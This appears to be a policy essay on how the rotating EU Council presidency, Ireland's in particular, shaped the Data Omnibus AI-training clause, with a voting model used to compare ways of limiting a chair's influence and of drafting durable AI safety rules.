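| Government | Position on the AI clause |
|---|---|
| Germany | Restore Article 88c without its last clause, because the recital works only together with an article |
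| Czechia | Restore the article in some form before the Council closes its position |
| Poland | Discuss keeping the article, with better wording |
| Denmark | Regretted the removal, but no single change was a red line |
| Finland | Supported the recital, and could have accepted an article with changes |
| Luxembourg | Satisfied with the recital |
| France | Accepted the recital apart from the reference to artists |
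| Netherlands | Strongly supported the removal of the article, and wanted to delete or tighten the recital |

Austria, Estonia, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain did not raise the article after the June meeting. Ireland, Bulgaria and Lithuania are missing from both sets of comments, so the comments don't show what Ireland wanted before it took the chair. Ireland and Lithuania were the next two chairs and may not have commented for that reason. But a country can be missing from a compilation and still have a view. Germany was absent from the first set, and in the second it referred to written comments it had already made.

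The demand for an article predated Ireland's presidency. Germany and Czechia had already pressed for it, and Poland and Denmark leaned the same way. But these four governments were not a majority. With about 30% of the EU's population, they could not even block the bill, unlike the four governments behind the ban on sexual images. Other governments may have wanted the article too and left Germany to argue for it, but the June comments did not force a chair to restore it.

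Finland's answer may be the most revealing because Finland could accept either version. If most of the silent governments held the same view, either an article or a recital could have passed, and the chair could choose between them. Tallberg expects a chair's own preferences to matter in this situation.

### The October text and vote

The wording of Article 88bis gives Scott and Colfer some support. Germany had asked for Article 88c "subject to the deletion of the last clause", and the Commission's version of that article ends with the unconditional right to object. According to noyb, the Council's version instead refers to two existing GDPR articles, on the ordinary right to object and on a company's general duties, which would apply anyway. Whether Germany meant only the last few words or the whole list of safeguards, the deletion would have removed the unconditional right to object.

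Ireland therefore did not simply restore the Commission's text. Its version left out the part that Germany disliked and that several governments had already called hard to implement during Cyprus's presidency. The article's content therefore probably came at least partly from other governments. That does not make the article neutral, because AI companies presumably preferred this version too.

Ireland also left most of Cyprus's compromise unchanged. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the mandate keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed a narrower one, under which some data would no longer count as personal for companies that could not identify the people behind it. Companies would have gained from that as well, and Germany wanted something close to it. But most governments had opposed changing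 the definition, and Finland had called the question a red line.

Ireland restored the AI clause but did not try to restore the definition, as it would have if it had simply wanted to give technology companies as much as possible. Its restraint on the definition shows that it respected a clear majority, or at least did not think it could defeat one. There was no clear majority for or against the AI clause. A chair that favored the clause would have made the same choices as a neutral chair trying to win over Germany, Czechia and Poland after Cyprus had failed to get a mandate.

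The vote on 21 October, which Germany, Austria and Estonia lost, doesn't help distinguish between these explanations either. The Netherlands did not join them, although a majority of its lower house had backed a motion against training AI on personal data without consent. The Dutch government may have changed its mind about the article, or accepted it for the sake of the rest of the bill. The governments voted on the whole mandate, so the result shows only that most of them could tolerate Article 88bis.

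noyb wrote that the article passed with the support of Germany and other large countries, whereas *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* lists Germany among the three countries that opposed the bill. Both can be right, since Germany wanted the article but objected to other parts of the bill, above all the definition of personal data. If Ireland restored the article mainly to win Germany's vote, the concession failed, though it may have won over Czechia and Poland, which did not vote against the bill.

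### What the case can show

Germany and Czechia were demanding an article before Ireland had any power over the draft, so the idea did not come from the Irish presidency. Cyprus heard the same demands and refused, so the demands alone did not settle the matter. Something changed between 11 June, when Cyprus last explained its refusal, and 3 September, when Ireland's draft appeared.

Other things changed besides the chair. The ambassadors had failed to agree on Cyprus's text, which gave any successor a reason to offer the dissatisfied governments something new. Companies had two more months to lobby. Heads of government may have pressed their ministers after the June summit. Any of these could have brought the article back, even under a chair with no interest in AI.

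Cyprus's drafts are not a neutral baseline either, because they were also one chair's view of what the Council wanted. People who call Ireland biased tend to treat them as the Council's actual position. In April, Cyprus judged that the article should be removed, and its own preferences are unknown here, as they are on the AI Omnibus. If it had underestimated support for the article, Ireland was correcting a slant instead of introducing one.

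Comparing national positions before and after the handover would narrow this down. The most useful documents would be any written comments that governments sent in July and August, before Ireland wrote its draft. One could record whether each government wanted an article, a recital or neither, or would accept any of them, and compare that with its position in June.

If, by August, governments such as Luxembourg and France had started to ask for an article, Ireland was following them. If their positions had not changed and the draft changed anyway, Ireland probably used its own judgement, though it could have learned something in unrecorded private talks. If governments began to support an article only after 3 September, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have been persuaded or might just have accepted the draft. Researchers could request these documents, as Häge did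 his meeting records, and would need to cover only one clause and at most 26 governments.

The rest of the bill could serve as a control. It contains dozens of provisions, and Ireland has an obvious national interest in only some of them. If Ireland's drafts moved towards what a minority had wanted in June mainly on provisions that matter to companies headquartered in Ireland, that would be hard to explain as honest brokering. If they moved just as often on subjects like the reuse of public records, the critics' case would be much weaker. This test would also help account for changes in the political mood, which should have affected the other provisions too.

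The bill will pass through at least one more chair. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), published two weeks before the Council's vote, Stroebele Romero reported that the governments were close to agreement while the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart. Once the Parliament has a position, Lithuania, as the next chair, will decide how hard to fight for Article 88bis. If the Parliament offers a recital in exchange for something else, Lithuania will recommend whether the governments should accept it.

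## How to limit the chair's hold over the process

In July 2026, about 50 academics asked Ireland to hand its digital and tax files, including the Data Omnibus, to Lithuania, the next country in line to chair. They made the request in the AI Accountability Lab's *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*. Peter Burke, an Irish minister, replied that his country was an "independent, honest broker", and Ireland kept the files.

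Recusal is the bluntest way to limit a chair because it removes both scheduling power and proposal power. Other measures leave the chair in place and make its choices easier to see or challenge.

### Handing a file to another country

The Council's rules make it easy for a willing chair to hand over work. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) lets the three countries of a trio divide the work as they like if they agree. A presidency can also ask a trio partner or the next presidency to stand in for it. Ireland could have asked Lithuania, which was both a trio partner and the next presidency, or Greece, the other trio partner. But a stand-in acts on the presidency's instructions, so Ireland would formally have remained in charge.

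Replacing an unwilling chair is much harder. The same rules let the Council choose a different chair for a working party by qualified majority, and 14 governments can force a vote that the presidency does not want. In principle, a qualified majority could take a working party away from the presidency. But the provision for choosing a different chair seems to be meant for permanent arrangements, and it does not cover Coreper.

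Hungary's turn as chair in the second half of 2024 showed how reluctant governments are to go further. The EU had suspended funds to Hungary over the rule of law. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, proposed in its *Comment on the exercise and order of the Presidency of the Council* (2023) that Spain and Belgium, Hungary's trio partners, should chair any meeting that touched on the subject. Failing that, it argued, EU leaders could postpone Hungary's turn by qualified majority, since the order had already changed six times. Verfassungsblog's *An Inconvenient Constraint* (2023) replied that the treaty entitles every country to an equal turn, and that no earlier change had denied a country its turn against its will. Germany, for instance, had asked to move its turn because of an election.

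Trio partners are unlikely to enforce limits on the chair because they share an 18-month programme with it. Before Hungary's Council presidency, its partners Spain and Belgium called postponing it "counterproductive", according to CER's *Will Hungary's presidency rock the EU?* (2024). Hungary served its full term.

Governments did use a milder remedy, the right of any government to put an item on a ministers' agenda by asking 16 days ahead. In November 2024, with Hungary in the chair, the ministers' agenda covered the rule of law in five countries, including Hungary, apparently because Germany and others had asked for it (Agence Europe, *EU countries to take stock of state of Rule of law*). This right limits the chair's power over scheduling with almost no drawbacks, but it only gets a subject discussed and does not change who drafts the text.

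The best-known handover that did happen is a discouraging precedent. Denmark had opted out of EU defence policy, so when it took the presidency in July 2002, Greece, the next in line, chaired the defence meetings. IAI's *Observatory on European defence, July-August 2002* (2002), from an Italian foreign policy institute, noted that Greece was directly involved in the dispute with Turkey that was blocking an agreement between the EU and NATO. The handover had moved the chair from a country with little stake in the outcome to one with a large stake. It also blurred responsibility. Agence Europe (2002) reported that the Danish minister representing the Council could not answer a question on defence in the European Parliament and referred the questioner to Greece.

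Denmark's conflict was easy to define because its opt-out was in the treaties, but economic interests are less clear-cut. Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set*, noted that France chaired negotiations on farm policy in 2022 without comparable calls for it to step aside, although it is the largest producer and recipient of farm funding. If having a stake were enough to disqualify a chair, few countries could chair anything important. I think this is a good argument against barring a country from chairing a whole policy area, but a weaker one against having it hand over a single file or clause that matters far more to it than to anyone else.

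### Chairs who stay for years

The EU has replaced rotation with a standing chair for foreign policy and for the euro. Since 2009 the High Representative, in effect the EU's foreign minister, has chaired foreign ministers' meetings, and the High Representative's officials chair most of the working parties below them. Javier Solana, who held an earlier version of the post, thought the permanent chair would be the greatest benefit of the change, according to SIEPS's *Diplomacy Under Pressure*.

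This reform ended the six-month rotation of the foreign policy chair, but it did not reduce the chair's powers. The Jacques Delors Institute (2018) described how Catherine Ashton, the first to hold the new post, set the foreign policy agenda and drafted the foreign policy texts for EU summits. The rotating presidency continued to chair only some of the bodies involved, notably Coreper.

The evidence on whether permanent chairs work is mixed. Most assessments of the first three High Representatives were positive and credited them with making the EU more coherent abroad, according to ELIAMEP (2020), a Greek think tank. But Juncos and Pomorska, who studied the officials chairing the working parties, wrote in *The Role of EEAS Chairs in Council Negotiations* that recent deadlocks challenge the expectation that permanent chairs would make negotiations more effective. Foreign policy is a poor test,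 however, because most decisions need unanimity and no chair can override a veto.

The euro area's finance ministers, who meet as the Eurogroup, elect one of their number as president by simple majority for a term of two and a half years, according to the Council of the EU. Unlike rotation, election lets members choose a moderate. But every president so far has also been a serving national finance minister, which Transparency International EU calls a "built-in conflict of interest". It also warned that the continuity of the Eurogroup's work depends on domestic politics. Ireland's Paschal Donohoe was standing for a third term in June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Opening of procedure for renewing Presidency of Finance Ministers*. In December the ministers elected a Greek successor, with the Cypriot minister chairing for the day.

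Three full terms would last seven and a half years, as long as fifteen Council presidencies. This long tenure is the main argument against standing chairs. A company that wins over a standing chair may benefit for years, instead of having to start again with a new chair every six months. Governments that dislike the chair's drafts also lose the option of waiting for the next chair. A standing chair removes the luck of whose half-year a bill falls in, but a chair who leans one way may tilt every text in that direction.

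### Longer terms, overlapping terms and two chairs

Some reformers have wanted longer terms because short ones waste work. According to Häge, a 1979 report on the EU's institutions criticized "the virtual breakdown in Council work" under some bad presidencies, though it recommended giving the chair more authority and staff.

In the seven-member example, with an 18-month deadline and six-month terms, the text ends up at 49 if the first chair's position is 10 and at 51 if it is 90. If one chair serves for the whole 18 months, the results are 10 and 80. A longer term provides more continuity, but it also gives the chair much more proposal power, at least when a deadline is binding.

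Overlapping terms are a better compromise. Since 2002 the next presidency has been able to chair working-party meetings on a file before its term begins, if most of the work will fall in that term and the current presidency agrees. This lets the work continue when the presidency changes. The rules go further for the annual budget, where one country chairs the preparatory meetings below Coreper, even those held before its presidency begins. But continuity does not make a chair neutral, since countries in the chair still seem to gain from budget talks.

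Another idea is to appoint two chairs with opposed interests who must agree on every draft. In the example, they usually don't settle midway between their positions, because either can block a text and the one who minds failure less has the advantage.

| Who must agree on the offer | Result if there is no rule yet | Result if a rule at 30 is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Chair at 10 alone | 10 | 30 |
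| Chair at 90 alone | 80 | 50 |
| Chairs at 10 and 90 together | Between 10 and 20 | 30 |
| Chairs at 40 and 60 together | Between 40 and 60 | Between 40 and 50 |

The chair at 10 prefers no rule to anything above 20, so a co-chair at 90 can get a rule at 20 at most. If a rule at 30 is already in force, the two cannot agree on any change. Co-chairs with extreme, opposing positions therefore preserve the status quo, which for a new technology is often no rule. Two moderates from either side do much better, because they limit each other but cannot extract concessions from the group by threatening to block agreement.

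3GPP's rule that a group's chair and vice-chair normally come from different regions works a little like this. A multinational can join 3GPP through several regional bodies, so the *Working Procedures* (2025) require a company group with a candidate to declare a single regional designation, based on its headquarters, at least 30 days before the election. An engineer in Munich who works for a Chinese firm would normally stand as a Chinese candidate. But region is a rough proxy for interest, because a European and an American equipment maker may want the same standard.

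### Drafts that explain their changes

Publishing each draft with the changes marked and a reason beside each one limits the chair's proposal power without removing it, because a slant becomes easier to notice and fight. If members who used to tolerate a slant of up to five points on the seven-member scale before fighting a clause now tolerate only two, a four-point slant no longer survives.

The Council's rules already require its staff to publish legislative documents once they have circulated, and define these as anything drawn up or received in the course of making a law. But the rules also let a government withhold papers that reveal its position, even after the Council has adopted the law.

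The EU's courts have generally ruled in favour of openness. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the Council could not black out the names of governments that had proposed amendments, in a paper requested by the campaign group Access Info Europe. In 2018 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled that the Parliament should not have withheld the compromise column of trilogue tables from Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official. It ruled for him again in 2023, against the Council, over working-party papers on an accounting law. But each ruling came at least two years after the request, too late for anyone to use the documents to influence the text.

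Practice on the Data Omnibus was better. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) sets the comments of Austria, Spain, Latvia and Sweden next to the clauses of the presidency's draft. The comments show that Austria welcomed the unchanged definition of personal data and Sweden asked to keep discussing a new one. But the chair's answers are missing. Cyprus, for example, did not name the governments that had asked it to delete the AI clause. A list of who asked for each change, and why the chair accepted or refused it, would have made the argument over Ireland's later draft much easier to settle.

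A serious argument against openness is that a government loses face when it drops a demand it has made in public, so it may refuse to give way. The Council made a similar point in the Access Info case, and the judges answered that the public can understand that a proposal is a starting point. That is true of the public in general, but perhaps less true of a lobby group that has just won a minister's promise.

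Openness can also backfire by driving governments out of the written procedure and into the confessionals, where only the chair hears them. That would increase the chair's information advantage. I would therefore publish every draft and the chair's reasons immediately, but keep the confessionals private. Governments could still hint at their real limits, while the chair would have to defend its wording.

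### Rival texts and appeals

The most direct way to counter a chair's proposal is to offer an alternative. Governments in the Council can suggest wording, but the presidency may set a deadline for written amendments and ask delegations with similar views to choose one spokesman. The rules do not expressly require the presidency to put their wording to a vote in place of its own.

A stronger right might let any four governments, the smallest number that can block a law, propose one complete alternative text. The Council would choose between the two texts by simple majority, and the winner would still need a qualified majority to pass. On the seven-member scale, the member at 50 decides between any two texts, so a chair at 90 and a rival at 10 would both have to move their texts towards 50 to win. The limit of one alternative matters because a long series of votes between texts can produce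 almost any outcome.

This right would probably cause delays, as amendments did in the experiments by Frechette and colleagues. A chair who must defend every draft against a competing one may also stop looking for a deal. I doubt a single rival text would do that much damage, but nobody has tried it in the Council. The risk would be greatest on a bill like the AI Omnibus, where missing the deadline would have hurt almost everyone.

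Standards bodies rely more on neutrality rules and appeals. The ISO/IEC directives require a committee's chair to set aside any national position, and bar the chair from serving as a national delegate on the same committee. CEN and CENELEC have similar rules. These rules were designed for conflicts between countries, but the more common conflict in a standards committee is with an employer's interests.

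Under the ISO and IEC directives, a national member can appeal against a committee's decision, or its failure to act, to the body above the committee. The member can argue that the committee broke the rules or that the result is bad for trade, safety, health or the environment. But an appeal over a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisation's reputation. Firms and campaign groups can't appeal themselves and must persuade their national standards body to do so.

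Appeals at CEN and CENELEC normally go from a committee to the technical boards. This is awkward for the AI Act's standards, because those boards shortened the committee's procedure in October 2025. Appeals also tend to catch broken rules but miss biased judgement. When firms complained, 3GPP and the IETF found no bias. This may mean that their chairs behaved well, or that a chair can favour a side without breaking any rule.

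### Which measure suits which body

A legislature such as the Council should probably keep its short terms, which let members wait out a bad draft. The chair would still have a hold over wording, which the legislature can address by requiring the chair to explain drafts and giving members a limited right to propose a rival text. Handing a file to a successor makes sense only in rare cases, and only if the successor has less at stake than the chair. If every government could demand a handover, governments would fight about the chair instead of the bill.

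In a standards committee, the chair may stay for years and the members can't count on a successor, so the checks have to work during the term. Recusal is much easier than in the Council, because a vice-chair is usually present and can take over whenever the committee discusses a proposal from the chair's employer. Recusal would not have been enough in the boiler-code case, where the vice-chair worked for the firm with a stake in the answer and the chair helped him. Publishing the question, the answer and their drafters' names would have given Hydrolevel something to challenge straight away. 3GPP could also stop its chairs from deciding a contest by choosing which option is voted on first, simply by voting on both and holding a run-off if both reach 71%.

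**An appointed drafting group**, like the one behind the code of practice, has the fewest checks on its chairs. The participants have no vote, so they can't defeat a draft or adopt a rival one, and any appeal would go to the Commission, which chose the chairs. The choice of chairs therefore matters more than the rules they work under. Pairing two moderates with different views would help, as long as they can publish both versions of a clause when they disagree. The group should also publish the comments it receives, with company secrets removed, and explain its main changes. With about 1,000 participants and only nine months, it might have to explain only the disputed changes, such as the removal of discrimination from the list of risks.

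## How to write AI safety rules that survive a change of chair

Limits on the chair work only if other governments are willing to enforce them. Drafters can get some of the same protection by stating in the text what applies if members later fail to agree on anything new. In the seven-member example, that reversion point mattered as much as who was in the chair.

### Rules that no majority will leave

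In the example, no chair could change a rule set anywhere from 40 to 60. Campaigners with a friendly chair can lose by asking for more. If they get a rule at 80, a later chair at 10 can bring it down to 40, since the member at 60 likes 40 as much as 80. A rule at 60 would have stayed there. Laboratory evidence gives this some support, since Kormendi and Plott's committees also tended to end up at texts that no winning group would replace.

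The EU has a further safeguard, since governments cannot amend a law until the Commission proposes a change. But the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act only 15 months after it came into force, and once the Commission has proposed a bill, members can add things it never suggested. The AI Act bill was mainly about postponing deadlines, but it ended up including a new ban and an exemption for machinery.

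### What applies if talks fail

A protective default is a rule that takes effect automatically if negotiators miss their deadline. Its strictness matters a great deal.

| What applies if talks fail | Result with a chair at 10 | Result with a chair at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (0) | 10 | 80 |
| A rule at 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A rule at 70 | 50 | 70 |
| A rule at 100 | 20 | 90 |

A default at 100, stricter than any member wants, leaves the chair as much freedom as having no rule, because members will accept almost any proposal to escape it. Drafters who want to limit the chair should choose a default that most members could live with, even if an extreme one looks like better protection.

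Evidence from other fields, including Plott's experiments on airport committees, suggests that defaults matter, but harsh defaults can fail. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts meant to be so unattractive that a bipartisan committee would agree on something better. The committee failed to agree, the cuts began in March 2013, and Congress softened them before the end of that year.

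The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a protective default for some products and an unprotective one for others. For products such as toys and lifts, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the AI Act's duties can be replaced by equivalent product rules. It does so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given by the legislators. If it misses the date, the Act's duties presumably still apply in full.

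The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent duties to the machinery law. If the Commission is late, makers of high-risk AI for machines will only have to meet the machinery law's existing requirements. The negotiators could have kept machinery under the Act until the replacement took effect, which would have given manufacturers a reason to want the Commission to finish on time.

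### Start dates and late standards

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament both rejected the Commission's plan to start the duties on high-risk systems six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready. They instead set the latest dates in the Commission's proposal as fixed start dates.

If the date when duties begin depends on standards, anyone who can hold up a standard can delay the duties, including a committee chair whose employer will have to comply. Simcoe found that committees already slow down when money is at stake, and here the delay itself would be worth money. The final date would have limited the gain from delay, but a fixed date removes it.

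Legislators can still move a fixed date, as they did with the AI Act's original date because the standards were late. The EU also delayed the start of its 2017 medical device law by a year, and in 2023 gave older devices until as late as 2028, partly because too few testing bodies were ready. A fixed date protects a rule from the next chair only if the preparations are finished in time.

Postponing duties can also have permanent effects. Under the AI Omnibus, a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply regardless, by 2 August 2030. A lift controller that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt for years. The exemption will probably matter less for software that developers keep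 redesigning.

When standards are late, the European Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. *Article 41*, as published online by the Commission, sets the conditions. The Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Firms that follow the specifications are presumed to comply, and other firms must justify that their own solution is equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal its specifications for them.

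This is a default aimed at a standards committee. If the seven members were that committee and expected the Commission to set specifications at 50, a chair at 90 could no longer get 80 by letting time run out. This works only if the members believe the Commission would act. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that Commission officials had told EU lawmakers they were not considering specifications for AI at that point, which weakened the threat.

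The Commission used the same kind of power in 2022 to set specifications for high-risk medical tests, including tests for HIV. This shows that the power can replace missing standards, but not that it makes standards committees hurry. Using it also moves the choice from one chair to another, because the Commission drafts the specifications and chairs the committee of national officials that votes on them.

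In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for standards and clearer rules on when it can use common specifications. It wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still longer than the EU took to negotiate the AI Act.

### Expiry dates and reviews

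A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the example, a rule at 50 that no chair could change goes back to 0 on that date, and the result again depends on who holds the chair. Governments that dislike the rule could work out in advance which presidency would suit them.

The best-known case in another field is the US ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit. Congress did not renew it, so the ban ended in 2004 without opponents having to win a repeal vote. Even a law with broad support can lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protects US companies when they share information on cyber threats expired in the autumn of 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. A draft AI bill of June 2026 would have extended the law to fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed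 Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

A review clause is much safer because the rule stays in force during the review. The European Commission's online text of *Article 112* requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on other parts of the Act by August 2028 and August 2029, then every four years. The 2028 reports are due during Latvia's presidency. A Latvian chair could decide whether to put the findings on an agenda, but the Act would not change if the Council did nothing.

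The AI Act also gives the Commission's power to make delegated acts an expiry date that works like a review clause. Under Article 97, the power lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. Opponents therefore need a majority to end the power, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause its supporters would need one to keep it.

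Drafters who use expiry dates should attach them to exemptions. The June draft did this with its most disputed clause. The clause would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress did nothing, the states would then get their powers back. By contrast, the exemption for AI systems already on the EU market has an end date only for systems used by public authorities.

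### Making it harder to weaken a rule than to tighten it

Suppose tightening a rule takes five of the seven votes and weakening one takes six. The range that no chair can change grows from 40–60 to 40–75. If a rule is at 70, a chair at 10 could lower it to 50 if weakening took only five votes, but cannot lower it at all when it takes six, because the member at 75 would vote no.

The drawback is that five members who want a weaker rule have to keep the existing one. Because they would know this when they first vote, the member at 40 might accept a strict text today if a later chair could soften it, but refuse the same text if it would be almost permanent. A higher threshold may therefore produce weaker rules from the start.

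The AI Act can't set such a threshold for the Council, because the treaties fix how the Council votes. It does set unequal tests for the Commission to add and remove high-risk uses of AI. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it falls in an area the Act already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already listed there. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The new mechanism for toys, lifts and similar products also may not lower the overall level of protection. The Parliament and the Council can still delete an entry with an ordinary law.

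California shows that unequal thresholds can operate for decades when voters impose them on a legislature. Since 1978 the state has needed two thirds of each house to raise taxes, but not to cut them. Its 2020 privacy law, which voters also passed, lets legislators amend it by simple majority only in ways that further its purpose. These examples don't show how much difference the thresholds made, because Californians might have kept taxes down and privacy protected without them.

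### Figures that the Commission can change

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, which triggers extra duties for the most capable models, will go out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations now would need about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, far below the threshold. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect because it brings more ordinary models over the threshold.

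*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to update the training-compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk regardless of how much compute was used to train it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

Delegating the figure to the Commission takes it out of the presidency's control, because no chair redrafts a delegated act. The Parliament or the Council can only reject the act within three months, which either can extend to six, or revoke the Commission's power altogether. But the Commission gains a lot of room to change the figure. Suppose the figure stands at 50 on the seven-member scale and the Council needs five of the seven members to reject a change. The Commission can then move it to anything from 30 to 70, because only four members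 would object at either end, whereas no chair could have moved it at all.

The example leaves out the Parliament, whose separate veto narrows the range. The chair also keeps some scheduling power, because objections must reach a vote before the deadline. A presidency that likes the act has no reason to hurry, so other governments would have to force the item onto the agenda.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is good evidence that adjustable figures can work. Two thirds of its parties can change the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. The parties have repeatedly used this procedure to phase chemicals out faster. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment. AI is a harder case because scientists could measure the ozone layer, while experts still disagree about how to measure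 what makes a model dangerous.

### Rules in several places

A developer that sells in several jurisdictions has to satisfy all of them, so one country's lax chair does less harm if another has a strict rule. Suppose the rule in each jurisdiction independently has an even chance of ending up at 10 or at 80. The developer then faces at least one rule at 80 half the time with one jurisdiction, 75% of the time with two, and about 88% of the time with three.

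These odds are accurate only if the jurisdictions decide independently. The same companies lobby everywhere, so the odds overstate the benefit. The benefit also depends on the type of rule. A developer trains a model once, so a duty to test it before release tends to cover customers everywhere, but a developer can limit labels on AI content to the jurisdictions that require them.

The United States is the main current example. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states kept passing AI laws after the Trump administration turned against rules it considered burdensome. The June draft would have suspended part of the protection these laws provide. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

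By early December, Congress had three main AI proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One was a revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the June draft. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the third would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law. If one passes and a later Congress weakens it, the state laws will remain in force.

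That protection lasts only as long as the federal government lets states set their own rules. For decades, the United States let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the federal ones, and other states could copy them. In 2025 Congress and the president cancelled California's permission for several of its newest rules. The EU has less overlap to lose, because the AI Act mostly prevents member states from adding stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

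### The objection from the speed of AI

All these devices make a rule harder to change, even if it was badly written or meant for a technology that no longer exists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation group METR, that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long skilled people take to do the task. At that rate, task length triples during one presidency, grows tenfold in a year, and grows about 18-fold in the 15 months that the Council used to take on average to reach a first agreement.

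METR's time horizon trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That still means growth of eight to 13 times a year. The time horizons themselves are less certain, and the re-analysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

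In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that such measurements exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. He also finds that OpenAI's own figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts imply. If he is right, legislators have more time than the trend suggests, but a rule that stands for ten years would still cover systems very different from those its drafters knew.

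In the example, suppose that AI becomes more dangerous and every member now wants a rule 20 points stricter, so that their ideal points run from 30 to 110. The rule at 50 is no longer in the safe range, because five members want a stricter one. A chair who has moved from 90 to 110 raises it to 70, while a chair who has moved from 10 to 30 makes no proposal and leaves it at 50. The chair therefore matters again, and a rule that is hard to change favours members who are content with the old one.

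A rule can also be too strict by mistake. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the AI Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. To people who share her view, requiring six votes to weaken the Act would lock in the mistake. Overlapping rules have the same drawback, since a developer has to follow the strictest rule even when it is the worst one.

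A common reply is that the law should permanently require developers to test for and reduce serious risks, while officials update the thresholds and test methods in annexes or delegated acts. Such updates are much faster than a new law, but the three months that the Parliament and the Council have to object are alone almost as long as one doubling. An update can also change which developers the duty covers. If the Commission raised the training threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the wording of the duty would stay the same, but many developers would no longer have to fulfil it.

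Another approach is to write the duty so that what it requires can change without an amendment. The new EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people exempts providers with reasonable safeguards, and the law's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. As better filters appear, the minimum rises, whoever holds the chair. The drawback is uncertainty, because a small company can't look up what the state of the art is, and regulators in different countries may define it differently.

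A review with a firm date forces legislators to reconsider a rule without removing the protection if the talks fail. Some critics would prefer a sunset clause because it also forces legislators to think again, and that argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects. Reviews are easy to ignore, but a default can help here too. If the Commission has not reviewed a threshold by a given date, the existing exemptions from the duty could lapse until it does, which would give companies an interest in a prompt review.

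The training-compute threshold needs a safeguard against weakening as well as a review. The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list only if overall protection does not fall, but the clause on the compute threshold has no such condition. Adding one would let the Commission tighten the threshold as fast as the technology requires, but would make it show that loosening the threshold would not let dangerous models through. "Overall protection" is a vague test, and the Commission would be the first to interpret it. A developer or government that disagreed could ask the EU's courts to annul the change, though a ruling might take years.
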